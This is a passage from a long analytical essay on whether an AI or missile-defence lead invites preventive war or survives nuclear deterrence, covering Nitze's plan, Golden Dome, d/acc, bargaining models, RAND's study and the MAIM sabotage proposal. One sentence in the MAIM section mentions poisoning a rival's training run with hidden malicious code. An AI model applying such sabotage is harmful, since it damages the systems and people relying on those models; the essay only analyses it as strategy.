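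Some supporters of the shield, including Daniel Graham, a retired general who led the group High Frontier, saw the conditions as an attempt to kill the programme. General William Burns, who had served on one of Nitze's negotiating teams, replied that they were meant to stop only an early and imprudent deployment. In *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), an essay on Arms Control Wonk, the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon comes closer to Graham's reading. He argues that the conditions put deep cuts in nuclear weapons ahead of the shield, in terms that hardliners could not easily oppose. He adds that Nitze had also come to believe sincerely in abolishing nuclear weapons.

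Nitze's plan had three phases:

- **Near term, about ten years.** Both sides make radical cuts in offensive weapons and continue to rely on retaliation. American research on defences stays within the ABM Treaty.
- **Transition, possibly lasting decades.** Both sides deploy defences that meet the conditions, at a measured pace, and deterrence rests on a mixture of offence and defence.
- **Ultimate phase.** Nuclear weapons fall to zero, and widespread non-nuclear defences guard against cheating.

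Nitze called the transition a "cooperative endeavor" because he thought the wrong mixture of offensive and defensive forces could give one side an incentive to strike first in a crisis. The worked example shows why neither side could manage the mixture alone. A shield that stops 200 warheads fully protects the leader if the rival has cut its force to 200. But halfway through those cuts, when the rival has 600 warheads, a first strike by the leader that destroys four fifths of them leaves 120, and the shield stops them all. If the rival struck first, 400 would get through. The leader would therefore have a strong reason to strike first just as the rival was giving up its weapons. No sensible government would accept the rival's position unless its opponent was cutting too and it had some defences or well-hidden forces of its own.

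Nitze's three conditions do not remove this problem, because they apply only to the defence and not to the offensive forces that accompany it. A defence that works, survives attack and costs less than the missiles it stops is the kind a rival should fear most if only the leader has it. Nitze's plan relied on cooperation to protect against that danger.

Officials doubted that the shield was compatible with arms reductions. A week after the speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam dictated a note, reproduced by the Office of the Historian, asking how the administration could reconcile its emphasis on the shield with deep reductions. The Soviets were saying that they would have to build more missiles if the shield went ahead. Senator John Kerry was blunter, in a remark quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* (1985): "you cannot have SDI and arms control at the same time".

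Supporters replied that the shield would make the Soviets negotiate. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, officials said Moscow would have no veto over deployment, and that a cheap enough defence would leave the United States safer even if the Soviets refused to talk. Gray was franker, arguing that a good agreement probably required the Soviets to expect a balance "increasingly to their military disadvantage", and that their anxieties drove arms control. This may be sound bargaining, but it means frightening a nuclear power into cooperating with the prospect of its decline, and the plan has little to offer if the fear produces something other than a treaty.

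### What Golden Dome is for

Officials now draw on several of these arguments to explain the purpose of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile-defence programme. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said the priority was to defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Decapitation means a surprise attack on the people who would order retaliation. The first stage, due by 2028, would link existing systems to defend against those two threats. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

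Protection against decapitation should by itself steady deterrence, for the same reason that protecting command posts does. The argument for a thin shield also covers protection against a small state's missiles. But President Trump's order of January 2025 went much further, calling for a design to defend against missile attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The Space Force is also running a prize competition for space-based interceptors, with flight tests to begin in 2027. Officials in Moscow or Beijing could reasonably read Guetlein's account as describing the first stage and the order as describing the goal. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that the system could cause an arms race without providing the promised protection.

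Gray answered that charge in the 1980s by arguing that the Soviets would try to counter anything that threatened their war plans, including better submarines, mobile missiles and harder silos, so defences were not special. This is only partly right, because although a rival may well respond to a submarine it cannot find, the submarine does not threaten the rival's ability to retaliate as a nationwide shield does.

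### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in a November 2023 essay. In the debate over AI, it is a recent version of the idea that some technologies are safer to advance than others. Buterin wanted to speed up technology selectively, rather than halt it or speed up all of it. In a later essay, quoted by CryptoRank, he urged people to "build technologies that shift the offense/defense balance toward defense". The fields that *The d/acc Vision* attributes to Buterin (2024) include biological defence, secure cryptography, decentralised AI and tools that help the public judge what is true. 80,000 Hours reports that Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit, called d/acc one of the most important ideas in the world, and that his start-up incubator launched a programme based on it.

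Buterin's main claim, as ChainCatcher summarises it, is that the darkest periods in history tend to come when attack has a large advantage over defence. The political scientist Robert Jervis made a related argument in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), but he included a second variable, whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Together, the two variables give four situations.

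| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: states that want only safety still threaten one another | Arming still causes alarm, but states can often be safe without endangering others |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can recognise it coming | Safest: states can protect themselves without frightening anyone |

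D/acc tries to move the world from one where offence has the advantage to one where defence does. Most of the trouble with missile shields concerns a separate question, whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. Jervis judged that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to protect its army on the battlefield, even though such missiles seem purely defensive because they must wait for an enemy to come to them.

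Nuclear weapons further complicate the labels "offence" and "defence". Jervis pointed out that between nuclear powers, the ability to retaliate serves as defence because it makes attack pointless. On that reasoning, anything that weakens retaliation counts as offensive, including a shield over cities as well as counterforce missiles. Short-range interceptors that can cover only a silo field count as defensive, because they protect the ability to retaliate. A rival could often tell the two kinds of missile defence apart by their range and location, but not if the leading state could quickly extend its network.

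If Buterin's category meant only technology that protects, it would include the city shield. It probably doesn't include it, because the "d" in d/acc also stands for decentralised and democratic. According to Unchained, Buterin argues that a decentralised society that invests in defence is discouraged from attacking others. A national missile shield controlled by one government does not have that property.

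Who holds the protection matters even for the technologies that d/acc favours most. A vaccine that anyone can make protects everyone from a pathogen, but a government that kept the vaccine secret could protect its own people while releasing the pathogen on others. A state whose AI finds a flaw in widely used software can publish the repair, or it can quietly fix its own networks and keep the flaw for use against its rivals. Vaccines and software patches are much easier to share than a missile shield, although Reagan offered to share his. A state that leads in AI and wanted to use it to become safer without alarming its rivals could publish the patches and put short-range interceptors beside its silos, though neither step would protect its cities from a nuclear attack.

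## The case that a temporary lead invites preventive war

The case for expecting preventive war starts from how the balance of power may change. Publishing patches and defending silos might reassure a rival about what the leader can do this year, but both governments also have to think about later years, when the rival may be much weaker than it is now or may have caught up. On this argument, the expected change could lead to war even without a crisis, a false alarm or a reckless government.

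### Why two well-informed governments might fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. A government that expects a war to win it 70 per cent of a disputed territory, at a cost worth 10 per cent, should accept any offer above 60 per cent. An opponent facing the same cost should be willing to give up as much as 80 per cent, so both should prefer any deal between those two figures to war.

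The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and offered three answers. Governments may misjudge each other because they conceal how strong or determined they are. The thing they are fighting over may be hard to divide. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to use that strength. Even if it sincerely promises restraint, no court or police force could hold it to the promise.

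In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that commitment problems explain more wars than Fearon had thought, including many over things that are hard to divide. In his account, war becomes a danger when power shifts so far and so fast that a declining state would lose more by waiting than by fighting.

### An illustration in two rounds

This illustrative example uses invented numbers. The leader and the rival divide a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds. They can bargain in each round, or fight a war in round one that settles both. The leader would win a war in round one with probability p and a war in round two with probability q. War reduces the leader's payoff by c, in the same units as the prize.

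If the leader fights now, it expects 2p − c. If it waits, the rival can give it at most the whole prize in round one, worth 1. In round two, the rival will offer only what the leader could get by fighting then, which is q − c, or nothing if c is greater than q. So the leader fights now if 2p − c > 1 + max(0, q − c).

Suppose AI gives the leader a 90 per cent chance of winning now. The table shows what the leader should do if the rival catches up by round two (q = 0.5) and if the lead lasts (q = 0.9).

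| Leader's chance in round two (q) | Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | Fight |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Fight |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | Wait |

When the lead is temporary and war costs 0.1, the leader fights even though there is a deal both states would prefer. The leader could take all of today's prize and three quarters of tomorrow's, for a total of 1.75. The rival would keep 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 it could expect from a war before counting its own costs. But once the rival has caught up, it has no reason to hand over three quarters of tomorrow's prize, because it can keep the peace by offering 0.4. The leader foresees this in round one, so it attacks.

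When war would cost the leader 1.0, it waits. If a shield then cuts that cost to 0.3, the leader again chooses to fight, with the switch coming at 0.8. Below 0.5, cutting the cost further doesn't make war more tempting, because it also lowers the cost of carrying out the leader's threats in round two, which improves what it can get by waiting.

Nuclear retaliation could easily do far more damage than the prize in dispute is worth. If the damage would be 20 times the value of the prize, a shield has to prevent more than 96 per cent of it before the leading state would fight. The small shield in the earlier example stopped 180 of the 200 warheads that survived a first strike. If damage is proportional to the number of warheads, the remaining damage would be twice the value of the prize, which is still much too high.

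A leader that expected to keep its lead would not fight even at a cost of 0.1, because it could do at least as well by bargaining from a stronger position in both rounds. A temporary lead therefore gives its holder more reason to fight than a lasting one.

### What would satisfy a declining rival

Now suppose the rival is the declining state. Its chance of winning a war is 0.3 today and will be 0.05 in round two, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The rival expects 0.5 from fighting now and nothing from round two if it waits, so it will accept any offer of at least half of today's prize. The leader does better by offering half than by fighting, because it keeps half of today's prize and all of the round-two prize, for a total of 1.5, compared with 1.3 from war. The rival fights only if the leader cannot concede enough today.

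The leader might fail to make this offer for ordinary political reasons. It would have to give half the prize to a rival with a 30 per cent chance of winning, and it might suspect the rival of bluffing. The leader could give up less of the prize if it also made a concession on its AI programme. If it slowed the programme enough for the rival's chance of winning to fall only to 20 per cent, the rival would accept 40 per cent of the prize today.

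The result also depends on how far ahead the two governments look. Suppose there are five rounds instead of two, and the rival is stuck at 0.05 after the first. The rival then expects 1.4 from fighting and at most 1.1 from waiting, even if the leader gives it the whole first prize, so no concession today would be enough to keep it from fighting. A longer future also strengthens the leader's motive, because a war costs the same however many prizes it settles. A leader that will fall to 0.5 and stay there would fight at any cost below 3.5, compared with 0.8 when there are two rounds.

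### RAND's study of preventive attack

The example does not show how likely a war is. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), assesses that likelihood for AGI. It sets out a framework of the factors that push governments towards preventive war and applies it to three scenarios. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later RAND report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

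The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes the report's four variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power;
- how effective the available preventive strategies would be;
- how much those strategies would cost;
- whether the government thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The two-round example includes the shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack and its cost, but it assumes the conflict by having each state take everything its strength allows. Real governments often expect milder treatment from stronger states. Canada, for example, has long lived beside a much stronger neighbour without planning a preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives these expectations a large role. It concludes that American promises would be hardest to believe if rivals were sure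 that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to trample them, but that reassurance could work quite well if they had doubts.

According to the RAND paper, the pressure to attack is greatest when governments believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first mover's advantage will last. Clark therefore concludes that explaining to heads of government how powerful AI might become would leave them better informed, but might also make them more willing to attack.

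The holder of a monopoly on AGI is plausibly the likelier attacker. It knows that the technology works and could use it in the attack, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a strong competitor on the basis of a forecast. The two-round example also supports this ranking, since a strong state in decline may want more than the whole of today's prize, while a weak one will accept part of it. But nobody has ever held a monopoly on AGI, so the ranking remains a judgement. It also depends on how much the attacker would lose. A monopoly holder facing a nuclear-armed rival has a great deal to lose, but a working shield would reduce that loss, so the finding that war is unlikely is least secure for a leader with such a shield.

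### Sabotage as a deterrent

The only possible outcomes in the example are war and a bargain, but many writers on AI expect something in between. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, think the rival will act first, probably starting with sabotage. Michael Mazarr summarises and then criticises their reasoning in his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

If a competitor races for superintelligence, other states may find themselves at its mercy if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project, whether by covertly interfering with training runs or by physically damaging the infrastructure. Every government can foresee this, so none makes an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the result to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition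 in which both superpowers had a second-strike capability. They propose combining the threat of sabotage with limits on the spread of AI chips and efforts to keep up in AI development.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which states could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might be enough, because governments could hold back their own projects to avoid provoking rivals. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it.

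A defensive lead would make a rival's threats of sabotage weaker each year if the leader's AI repaired flaws in its software and its interceptors protected its data centres. A rival that relied on those threats would have to act before the defences improved, so an arrangement meant to deter both sides would push one of them to attack early. Attacking data centres would also do little to interceptors the leader had already built.

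Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the proposal early on in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr's later essay restates their main objections. They thought the threat was not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also thought intelligence about the other side's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. And a state could block the attack if it reached superintelligence first, which gives it a reason to hurry.

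They worried most that both governments would watch each other with growing paranoia, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because it requires each side to stay ready to strike first against the other's AI.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, also contrasts MAIM with MAD. Under MAD, a nuclear attack is a clear red line, so a government knows when to respond. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that MAIM in its original form does not meet the established conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to punish anyone who crosses it.

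A shield has no clear threshold either. Interceptors arrive in batches, and nothing marks the batch that removes the rival's ability to retaliate. The rival might therefore attack far too early out of caution or wait too long out of hope.

### The replies, and one attempt at odds

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered critics by returning to the original premise that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable geopolitical advantage. Capable states, they argued, would probably threaten sabotage, and they think the right measures could make these threats stabilizing. If they are correct, the danger of a hair-trigger balance exists whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, and the remaining task is to manage it. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM would create the danger, but it does not show that sabotage would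 work.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects arguments from the original proposal, its critics and the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja. Delaney separates the claim that MAIM will happen from the claim that it should. For simplicity, Delaney assumes the United States leads and China is considering sabotage, though the roles could be reversed. Delaney then breaks the prediction that MAIM will happen into three steps and gives each a rough probability.

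There is about a 70 per cent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, could turn a small lead into a huge one. If this took months or years, China would probably have time to notice. A much faster explosion might catch China unawares, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. China might also doubt that AI would become that powerful, and Delaney notes that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

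**The probability that China then delays American development by at least six months is about 60 per cent.** China would have little reason to trust the United States to keep its earlier promises once American power was beyond challenge. But China might hold back because it feared escalation, or because it hoped to steal the models and catch up. Missile or bomb attacks on civilian AI projects would also break sharply with current practice, though Iran has already bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates during its conflict with the United States.

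The chance that the United States backs down is about 60 per cent. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining dominance, and China might accept limits on its own AI in return. But Washington might think China was bluffing, or hawks might see compromise as weakness.

Multiplying the three figures gives Delaney's overall estimate of about 25 per cent. This is the chance that the whole sequence occurs and slows AI development, not the chance of war. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China sees the danger and imposes the delay, and about a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. Much of that 17 per cent could be a contest of cyberattacks and repairs. The three figures are one analyst's guesses, and raising or lowering all three by ten points would change the overall estimate to about 39 or 15 per cent.

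Delaney also gives some answers to the red-line objection. An ambiguous threshold can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot any down. And a state that started with cyberattacks and minor sabotage would show its opponent where the limits were and leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

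The objection about hundreds of targets is also weaker if the rival only wants a delay, because it would not need to destroy every data centre. Computing power is highly centralised, and even successful efforts to protect it would slow the leader down. A rival might also insert hidden malicious code into a training run, or merely claim to have done so, leaving the leader unable to trust its own models for military work. But a few months' delay achieves much less than preventing a monopoly, and the rival would have to keep attacking, which would become harder as the leader learned from each attack.

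Analysts disagree about whether to make sabotage easier or harder. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want data centres in remote places, with security that leaves them somewhat open to foreign observation and cyberattack. Rivals could then interfere without killing many people or resorting to missiles. The RAND report on preventive attack instead recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack would take more resources and achieve less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI ecosystem more resilient, whatever course the race takes. Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM centred on resilience, along with promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI.

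Resilience is the better long-run strategy because, like protecting missiles, it makes a target less tempting to attack. But while the work is under way, a rival already considering an attack might think its last good chance is disappearing. Dispersing assets quietly before anyone is frightened should be much safer than a hurried programme in the middle of a race.

### Does racing provoke the attack?

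*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival, and to attack it before it was finished.

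They see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against. It might hide the project, which seems unlikely given the energy, chips and people involved. Or its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning to leave the project alone. In that case the race would be dangerously close, and the United States would have no safety margin for careful development.

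The lead will not last if China can steal the leader's models, but preventing theft gives China more reason to use force. Extreme security might also concentrate the project in a few places, making it more vulnerable to a single attack. This bears on Rehman and colleagues' objection, because three secret sites would be much easier for a rival to attack than several hundred commercial data centres.

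Katzke and Futerman recognise that a full nuclear exchange would be as bad for the attacker as American superintelligence. They think a rival might still gamble that it could keep a cyber or conventional attack limited, and that having non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely. A rival could take this gamble even if it found it unattractive, as long as it thought waiting was worse.

The argument that a temporary lead invites preventive war works only against people who already believe the lead would give a decisive advantage. If nuclear retaliation would survive superintelligence, both the case for racing and the rival's reason to attack weaken. The argument is also weaker for a purely defensive lead. A shield that stops a fifth of an all-out attack does not put the rival at the leader's mercy, though the rival may fear what the leader will develop next.

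They also argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other will, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will too. If racing alone is worth 9, that threshold rises to 50 per cent, and if it is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. They give winning a low value because they think a race could cause war, loss of control over the AI or the end of democracy at home. A government that thought those risks small would value winning more.

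A trust dilemma is also easier to solve than the commitment problem Fearon described. A state in a trust dilemma will keep its promise if it believes the other side will, whereas a state that becomes stronger in a commitment problem has a reason to break its promise even if the other side has kept its own. Katzke and Futerman's hopes for cooperation therefore apply best before anyone has a large lead.

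### Comparing the leader's and the rival's motives

| | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim of a preventive attack** | Keep the lead by stopping the rival's progress or destroying its missiles | Stop or delay the lead before it becomes decisive |
| **Expected lead that strengthens the motive** | A short one | A long one |
| **Effect of a shield** | Reduces the damage from retaliation | Makes waiting more dangerous |
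| **Main uncertainty** | Whether the attack and the shield will work well enough | Whether the lead is real and what the leader will do with it |
| **Alternative to war** | Bargain while strong, or slow the rival down by other means | Bargain, steal the technology or sabotage it |

A rival that expects to catch up in two years can afford to wait, provided it thinks it will be safe in the meantime. But its confidence may alarm the leader by suggesting that the lead will end in two years. Evidence that the lead will last calms the leader and frightens the rival. The worst case may be when the leader expects its advantage to vanish and the rival expects it to become permanent. Both would then have a reason to attack, and secrecy around military AI makes such a disagreement plausible.

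The rival's motive to strike should peak before the leader's, so the rival would have to decide on poorer evidence. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. The ambiguous period matters most for the rival, because an attack then could still stop the lead. The leader can wait until it knows what its own systems can do.

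Mazarr doubts either government will face such a moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so no single advance would let one state disarm another. He also points out that many advantages would take years of laboratory and factory work to realize. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts, by most accounts, see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

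Gradual change reduces the pressure to strike first in the two-round example. A leader that starts with a 90 per cent chance of winning has no reason to fight if it expects that chance to fall no lower than 80 per cent. Over five rounds, however, even a fall to 87 per cent is just enough to give it a reason, because the loss recurs in every later round. Slow change mainly reassures governments that do not look far ahead or that expect to find a remedy along the way.

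Rendall and colleagues also find little sign that China is racing for superintelligence, and they note that the United States has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were in an all-out race. But they think a preventive attack would become much more likely if one side could plainly see that an intelligence explosion was under way on the other side. They criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead because it seems to assume that China would not attack first, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses.

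They see a more immediate danger in Taiwan. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already dispute its status. A government that would never start a war over a data centre might be less willing to back down in a Taiwan crisis if it thought its position would be worse in a few years. Delaney makes the related point that sabotage would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting there. Such a war would start over a long-standing dispute, and the expected shift in AI power might only determine which side refused to compromise.

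## The case that nuclear retaliation survives an AI lead

Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI lead would become decisive only if military capability jumped too fast for other states to keep pace and the new capability could defeat nuclear retaliation. Several specialists in nuclear strategy doubt that any AI could defeat nuclear retaliation.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made this case in the Foreign Affairs essay *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). The country leading in AI could escape retaliation by destroying all of a rival's weapons in a "splendid first strike", by cutting the networks that carry the order to launch, or by stopping the missiles in flight. They think AI could help with each of these but is unlikely to make any of them reliable. Fearon, whose theory of commitment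 problems is the basis for much of the worry about preventive war, reaches a similar conclusion in the Perry World House and RAND collection, and he means that conclusion to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence.

The sceptics' argument has three premises: the threat of very little damage is enough to deter an attacker, a state can retaliate by many independent routes, and hiding weapons is much cheaper than finding them.

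### How little damage deters

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that even a small chance of one weapon surviving to retaliate could be enough to deter a first strike. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that failed to destroy one submarine could be denied any meaningful victory.

How well the leader's strike and shield must perform depends heavily on how many nuclear explosions the leader will tolerate. Suppose the rival has 1,000 warheads, and each has the same small, independent chance of surviving the strike and then getting past the shield. To be 95 per cent sure that none arrives, the leader must reduce that chance to about 1 in 19,500. To be equally sure that no more than five arrive, it must reduce the chance only to about 1 in 380, which is about fifty times higher.

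The argument therefore depends most on the premise about damage. If the leader would not accept even one nuclear explosion, the rival can deter it with fairly poor hiding places and delivery routes, but these have to be much better if the leader would accept five or fifty. AI has little direct effect on this premise, because how much damage is unacceptable is a political judgement.

Winter-Levy describes a rival school that disputes this case, called damage limitation, which has more support in the US government than among academics. Its members see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, so they value a strike that destroys 90 per cent of an enemy's arsenal. Most academics reply that the remaining 10 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would still devastate the United States. Both can be right because, as with the leaky shield, losing fewer cities is a weak reason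 to start a war in peacetime but a stronger one in a severe crisis.

The leader would also have to trust a plan that nobody could rehearse. Practising on the rival's real submarines or command networks might look like the start of the attack. Fearon does not see how even an advanced AI could estimate the odds of success when thousands of uncertain steps must go right together. If an attack has 1,000 steps and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them work only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent, the figure is 90 per cent. The leader would need to know which of those two reliabilities it had, and simulations could not settle the matter, because they would depend on guesses about networks the rival keeps secret. (A real plan would include backups, so the sums are too harsh. But nobody could test the backups against the real opponent either.)

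If so little damage deters an attacker, wealth and military strength matter much less than they used to. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. He compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. An AI boom could make the leader richer and improve its army without making it more willing to lose cities. But Fearon thinks AI could help a state seize marginal territory, where the other side cares less about the outcome.

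### How many routes retaliation has

A large nuclear power can retaliate from silos, submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, and each poses a different problem for an attacker. Silos are easy to find but hard to destroy. Mobile launchers can hide under bridges and in tunnels, and bombers can stay in the air. Seawater blocks radar, so submarine hunters rely mostly on sound, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Fearon relays a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States and Russia could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where foreign hunters could not follow.

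Cutting the chain of command might not prevent retaliation either. China, Russia and the United States have some command bunkers at least 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into the leading state's cities in advance, and Fearon asks why that should be impossible when smugglers move such large volumes of drugs. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields. Still, bombs hidden in another country's cities would be a terrible basis for peace, since their discovery could start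 a war.

Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of closing each of five routes for retaliation: silos, submarines, mobile launchers, bombers, and weapons that do not arrive by air. If the routes are independent, it has only a 59 per cent chance of closing them all. But they are not fully independent. Pimpale points out that the leader could use the same radar satellites to search for submarines and mobile launchers, and that a cyberattack on the command network could delay several kinds of force at once. If shared weaknesses left the equivalent of two independent routes, the leader's chance would rise to 81 per cent, but it would still be reckless to rely on those odds.

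Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of an arsenal. He considers mass mind control fanciful and doubts that, if it existed, nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems.

### Hiding and finding

The rival doesn't need to match the leader's AI to make its weapons harder to find. It can hang nets over roads, build dummy launchers or play recordings of submarines underwater. A launcher that doubles its speed can reach up to four times the area in the same time, and the attacker has to search or bombard all of it. Fearon adds that some choices are unpredictable in practice. If a commander picks a launcher's next hiding place by tossing a coin in private, the attacker can't predict the result, however much intelligence it has, though its sensors might still detect the launcher when it moves.

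AI can also help states hide their nuclear forces. The RAND researcher Edward Geist expects it to make military deception more effective and to act as a "fog of war machine". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with fears of a disarming strike. According to Fearon, Geist also argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable, even with quantum computers.

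The side searching for launchers does have real advantages, however. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and AI could use them to narrow down where a launcher might be. The US Navy set a precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy, who cites this history, says the advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike. The history still shows that a nuclear power can be slow to notice or fix a weakness in its most secure force.

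Pimpale disputes the premise that hiding weapons is cheaper than finding them. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, but only for the state that has the AI. The leader could then afford large fleets of radar satellites to look for the wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Other satellites would use lasers to search the top 200 metres of the sea in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. The rival could build more submarines and silos, but each might cost more to build than the leader would spend to counter it.

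A tenfold cut in the cost of finding a weapon makes finding it cheaper than hiding it only if finding it now costs less than ten times as much. That could be true of a submarine, which takes years and a great deal of money to replace, but it seems less likely for a camouflage net or a dummy lorry. Pimpale's argument therefore applies more strongly to expensive forces such as submarines, on which most American and all British nuclear deterrence depends, than to cheap methods of concealment.

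A thought experiment in a paper from OpenAI raises a similar worry about speed. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the science would be fifty years ahead of what planners expected for the end of the newest US missile submarines' service life. It would reach that point before the last of the twelve submarines first went to sea. A rival could also speed up its research on quieter submarines if it had good AI, but otherwise it would have to rely on what it already had.

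### Arsenals that only buy time

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the best reply to the sceptics, partly because it accepts so much of their case. It considers a strike on the weapons alone unlikely to defeat deterrence, and it expects a shield alone to cost too much and take too long. But it argues that an arsenal only gives a state more time, which is of little use unless the state can use AI to renew its forces.

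Suppose a rival has five ways to retaliate. The leader learns to block one every year, and the rival needs two years to develop a new one. The rival runs out in about ten years. If its own AI lets it develop one every year, it never runs out.

The leader could also combine methods that would fail separately. An attack on the command network might delay retaliation for minutes or hours, giving the leader more time to hunt down launchers, and a modest shield could then intercept the few missiles that survived. Such a combined effort is plausible, according to the essay. This weakens the sceptics' case, which examines submarines, launchers, shields and networks one at a time, though a combined plan would have even more steps that nobody could rehearse.

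Its verdicts on an American lead differ by country:

- **China:** the United States could probably not defeat its deterrent. China has only about 600 warheads and a less developed mix of forces than Russia, but it has its own AI industry. It could automate its factories, protect its leaders from AI-driven persuasion and develop new weapons. Each improvement would keep Washington uncertain for long enough to make the next.
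- **Russia:** it has a huge and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. Unless a country such as China supplied it with computing power and models, its economy and conventional forces would become obsolete, leaving it with little influence except the threat of nuclear war. The essay expects the United States to outgrow Russia until it is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was.
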